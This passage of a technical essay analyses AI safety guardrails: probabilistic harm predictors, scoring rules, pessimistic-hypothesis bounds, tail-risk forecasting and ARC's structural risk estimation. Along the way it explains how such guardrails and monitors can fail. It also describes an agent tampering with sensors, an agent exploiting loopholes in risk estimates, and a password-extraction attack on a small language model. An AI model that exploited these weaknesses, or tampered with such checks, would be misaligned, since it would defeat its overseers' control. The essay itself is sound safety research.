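Comparing two forecasts gives some protection because an error that changes both by the same factor cancels out. An error in only the first forecast remains, and this kind is more likely if the Predictor is accurate about ordinary operations but not about the dangerous change. The last row shows the effect of a floor on the probabilities. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues clip probabilities very close to zero or one to keep the log-odds finite, but they do not say what limits to use. If both estimates fall below the floor, clipping makes them equal, and the guardrail cannot distinguish them.

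### Small errors in probability, large errors in log-odds

The design does not specify a scoring rule. It requires only that the training objective be zero when the Predictor matches the posterior on every query and positive otherwise. Excess log loss and excess Brier score both meet this condition. One rule can still be safer than another because rules differ in the weight they give to small probabilities. Locality is not a factor, since every scoring rule is local for the yes-or-no questions the Predictor answers.

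Either rule would lead the Predictor to the posterior if computing power were unlimited, but some errors remain when it is limited. If the posterior probability of harm is 0.001 and the Predictor gives 0.000001, the two differ by less than 0.001 in probability but by 6.9 in log-odds. Log loss penalizes this error as much as a forecast of 55.4% for an event with a probability of 50%, while the Brier score penalizes it only as much as a forecast of 50.1%. A Predictor trained with the Brier score could therefore have an excellent average score even if its guardrail failed on small risks.

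Bengio, Richardson and colleagues define a test for overconfidence that could in principle catch such errors. The Predictor fails the test on a query if it gives a probability below ρ/2 when the posterior is above ρ, for a chosen level ρ, or if it makes the mirror-image mistake near one. The test misses the server error at ρ = 0.01, because the posterior of 0.001 is below that level, but catches it at ρ = 0.0005.

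Bengio, Richardson and colleagues ask for the share of failures to shrink to zero at every level ρ as training continues, which would eventually cover the server example. Their proof assumes that the Predictor's error in probability approaches zero on nearly all the queries it receives. That error must be below ρ/2 to guarantee a pass at level ρ. An operator who cares about risks of one in 10,000 would need errors below 0.00005, and the proof does not establish how much training that takes. The guarantee also limits only the share of queries the Predictor gets wrong, so a few dangerous ones could remain among them. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend caution in safety-critical uses.

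An operator can allow for the Predictor's error by adding a safety margin. If the error is at most 0.00002, an operator who wants to block risks above 0.0001 can block every action with a forecast above 0.00008. But if the error could be as large as 0.001, even a forecast of zero would not show that the risk was below 0.0001, and the guardrail would have to block everything. In log-odds, too, a margin cannot make up for an error of 6.9 when the guardrail must detect a rise of only 4.6.

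The design also reserves a minimum share of the training weight for safety-relevant queries, including those the guardrail uses. This should help, because a network with limited capacity could otherwise lower its loss more by improving its answers to common questions. But giving these queries ten times the weight multiplies the penalty for every error on them by ten under either scoring rule, so the penalty for the server error would still be about 3,000 times as large under log loss as under the Brier score.

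The Predictor can also miss a small risk when it answers a query by sampling possible explanations and averaging over them. Suppose the change is dangerous only if the servers and their backups share a power supply, and the posterior probability that they do is 0.001. If the Predictor draws 100 samples, there is a 90% chance that none includes a shared supply. The average would then show no danger, even though the network assigned the right probability to a shared supply.

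### What the safety argument covers

The main theorem in Bengio, Richardson and colleagues' paper addresses a different danger, in which training happens to produce a Predictor whose errors work together to let a harmful plan through. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harm, as judged by the posterior, by more than a set limit. They then group Predictors by their training loss and show that

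probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. They argue that both numbers should be small, but neither can be calculated in practice.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm usually requires many separate mistakes. In one example, a chatbot damages the mental health of 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approves 100 replies to each of them. If each mistake had an independent probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They give this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

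The mistakes may not be independent if the training loss hardly penalises understated risks. A Predictor that rounded every small risk down to almost nothing could make all 10,000 mistakes through that one tendency. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues note that their estimate of R could fail if the harmful errors lie in directions where the loss is nearly flat. The Brier score is nearly flat for small probabilities. Log loss is much steeper, though it too would allow large errors on risks of one in a billion.

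They explicitly leave out harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. A general tendency to understate small risks falls between the cases they include and exclude, because it involves no hidden goal but skews many decisions in the same direction.

The theorem also measures harm by the posterior, not by what would happen. If the data contain too little information about a hazard, the posterior may underestimate its probability, and a perfect Predictor would reproduce the error. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues treat this as a separate question.

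A series of decisions can be unsafe even when each forecast is accurate. If each of a million answers independently adds a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63%. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues therefore set a second limit, on the total risk over the whole period of use, and suggest dividing it among individual answers as a risk budget. An operator would still have to show that the guardrail keeps the total risk within that limit.

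### Using the most pessimistic plausible hypothesis

A guardrail can also act on whichever still-plausible hypothesis predicts the most harm, instead of averaging over all hypotheses. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compares the hypotheses to members of a committee, one of whom is right. If that member is in the minority, averaging the forecasts can hide the danger, but the highest forecast of harm can't be lower than the correct one.

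Taking the highest forecast of all would block nearly everything, so the method first removes implausible hypotheses. It ranks them by posterior probability and keeps a hypothesis only if it holds at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and those ranked above it. The bound is then

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any hypothesis that remains

With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds at every time and for every action, provided α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true hypothesis.

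The proof shows that evidence rarely counts heavily against the true hypothesis. The expected value of the reciprocal of that hypothesis's posterior probability never rises as data arrive. By Ville's inequality, a positive quantity with this property has at most a probability δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. The true hypothesis's posterior probability therefore has at most a probability δ of ever falling below δ times its prior. If it stays above that level, it also stays above α, and the true hypothesis remains in the set.

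Suppose a new server command is either harmless or causes a catastrophe once in 100 uses, and the operator initially considers the two possibilities equally likely. The table shows the predicted probability of catastrophe after a run of uneventful uses, with α just below its limit.

| Uneventful uses | Average over hypotheses | Pessimistic, δ = 0.05 | Pessimistic, δ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
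| 300 | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 400 | 0.0002 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000004 | 0 | 0 |

With δ = 0.05, the pessimistic method drops the dangerous hypothesis after 365 uneventful uses. At a threshold of 0.0001, it would then allow the command, while a guardrail using the average would keep blocking it until the 458th use. The pessimistic method can therefore be less cautious than the average, because hypotheses it has dropped no longer affect its estimate at all. A 5% chance that the bound fails is too high for an operator worried about risks of one in 10,000. Lowering δ to 0.0001 keeps the dangerous hypothesis in the set until after 986 uneventful uses.

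This method tolerates many errors in the posterior. After 300 uses, the dangerous hypothesis has a posterior probability of about 0.047. With δ = 0.0001, a model could understate that probability 900-fold without changing the bound, whereas the average would fall almost in proportion. But the method does not protect against a learned model that understates the probability of harm under the dangerous hypothesis. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues assume exact probabilities in their proofs. In an earlier version of the paper (2024), they list approximation errors as an open problem and warn that an agent might learn to find loopholes in the risk estimate.

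The bound also requires the true hypothesis to be on the list with a prior probability above zero. If it is missing, the posterior may never settle on one hypothesis. For example, suppose someone repeatedly tosses a fair coin, but the only hypotheses on the list are that it lands heads 60% or 40% of the time. The evidence will keep switching between overwhelmingly favouring one and overwhelmingly favouring the other. Even if the true hypothesis is on the list, the operator doesn't know which one it is, and so doesn't know its prior probability. The operator must therefore choose α low enough to cover every hypothesis that matters.

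Keeping several hypotheses can help when the record of harm may be wrong, for instance because an agent has tampered with the sensors. While the sensors work, "harm happened" and "the sensors recorded harm" fit the data equally well, so more data would not distinguish them. If α is low enough, both hypotheses probably remain, and the guardrail can block a first attempt at tampering because one of them predicts harm.

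### The cost of false alarms

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested the method in a simulated game. An agent chose among ten slot machines up to 25 times, without knowing how much each one paid on average. A payout above a fixed limit caused an explosion and ended the game. The limit equaled the highest average payout, so the best-paying machine had a 50% chance of exploding each time the agent chose it.

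An experiment compared the pessimistic guardrail with two others, one using the average over hypotheses and one using the true probabilities. Over 10,000 games, the results depended strongly on α. When α was close to one, the pessimistic guardrail used little beyond the most probable hypothesis, so it rarely blocked anything and the agent usually died early. When α was close to zero, it blocked almost every choice, so there were few deaths but also little reward. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as the guardrail that used the average.

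The experiment therefore shows no clear advantage for pessimism. It is also weak evidence about rare catastrophes, because explosions were common and the hypotheses included the true one. When harms are rare, averaging is more likely to obscure a hypothesis that predicts danger, but pessimism could also produce worse false alarms. A simple theory that fits all the data may still predict that a harmless action is disastrous, and the paper gives no limit on how often this would happen.

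False alarms can also perpetuate themselves. In the server example, the operator needs hundreds of uneventful uses to rule out the dangerous hypothesis, but the guardrail prevents them. The evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as a test system. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues suggest that a human mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour.

The method also takes a lot of computation, because the system must find every plausible hypothesis each time it considers an action, which is much harder than estimating an average over them. A simpler bound avoids finding the whole set. It is the highest value, across hypotheses, of posterior probability times probability of harm, divided by δ times the prior probability of the true hypothesis. In the server example, after 300 uses, this bound is 0.019 with δ = 0.05 but about 9 with δ = 0.0001, which is useless as a limit on a probability.

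### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Checking directly that a harm has a probability below 0.0001 takes about 30,000 cases without that harm. Extrapolating from less severe results can sometimes replace those cases. In the method introduced earlier, Jones and colleagues convert each query's probability p of producing a harmful answer to a score, −ln(−ln p). They fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare such queries are, then extend the line to predict the score of the worst query in a much larger set.

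Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the most dangerous 1% each have a probability p of at least one in a million of producing a harmful answer, and the most dangerous 0.1% have at least a one-in-10,000 chance. Between these two thresholds, −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, the most dangerous query in 10,000 would have a probability of about 0.002, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about 0.017.

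Jones and colleagues' forecasts of the worst query for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. But the average error in the logarithm corresponded to a factor of about 50.

These forecasts cover a model's actions but not their consequences. For example, they could help an operator estimate how often an agent will issue a destructive command, but not whether the command would destroy the data. An operator could also use this method to test a guardrail, by giving it many actions known to be dangerous and tracking how close it comes to allowing them in the worst cases.

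Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) explain in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* why the method usually overestimates the worst case. Part of the reason is that fitting a line to the ten highest scores in a small sample tends to make the forecast too high, whatever the model. The shape of the distribution can strengthen or weaken this statistical bias.

The forecast can be far too low when the test misses a rare group of dangerous inputs. If one command in 1,000 is in such a group, a test of 100 commands has a 90% chance of containing none, while 10,000 real commands would contain about ten. The forecast is then based only on ordinary commands. In one illustration, Schwarzer and Niekum told a small language model to keep a password secret. Their forecast for the worst prompt corresponded to about a 35% chance of revealing the password, but the true chance was 93%.

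One proposal is to train the model so that its failures become easier to predict. The loss adds up the squared differences between the forecast and actual scores of the worst cases. On its own, this loss often made models more predictable by making them more dangerous, so the method also blocks any update that would raise a task's risk. In the password experiment, the method reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold. It also made the worst prompt about as safe as direct training against leaks did, while changing the model's other behaviour much less. In a simple navigation game, it improved the forecasts about as much as direct training did.

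Both experiments were small, and the training data included examples of the rare dangerous group. The final test used new passwords but the same kind of attack. The method therefore offers little assurance about kinds of failure that nobody has found.

### Estimating risk from a network's structure

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the probability of catastrophe without finding any input that causes one. Suppose a network behaves catastrophically only when 20 internal features are active together, and each is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability of catastrophe is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, far too small to measure by sampling. If they are always active together, it is 1/100. An accurate estimate therefore depends on understanding how the features are related.

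The proposed method starts with a distribution of inputs and works through the network one layer at a time. At each layer, it approximates the distribution of the network's activations with a simpler one, such as a multidimensional bell curve or a sum of independent features. It then estimates the probability that a "catastrophe detector" would flag the output. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to build a detector with the necessary properties.

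One version of the method chooses each approximation by minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the excess log loss. Because this divergence is an average, the approximation may leave out a feature that is almost useless for describing typical inputs but essential for predicting catastrophe. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a "lethality" feature. It wants a loss that is more sensitive to errors affecting the probability of catastrophe, and calls defining one a major open question. The risk of omitting such a feature resembles the original worry about log loss, but it comes from averaging combined with a limited approximation rather than from locality.

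When the Alignment Research Center published the proposal, it had not yet outperformed methods based on importance sampling, which also did best in Wu and Hilton's tests.
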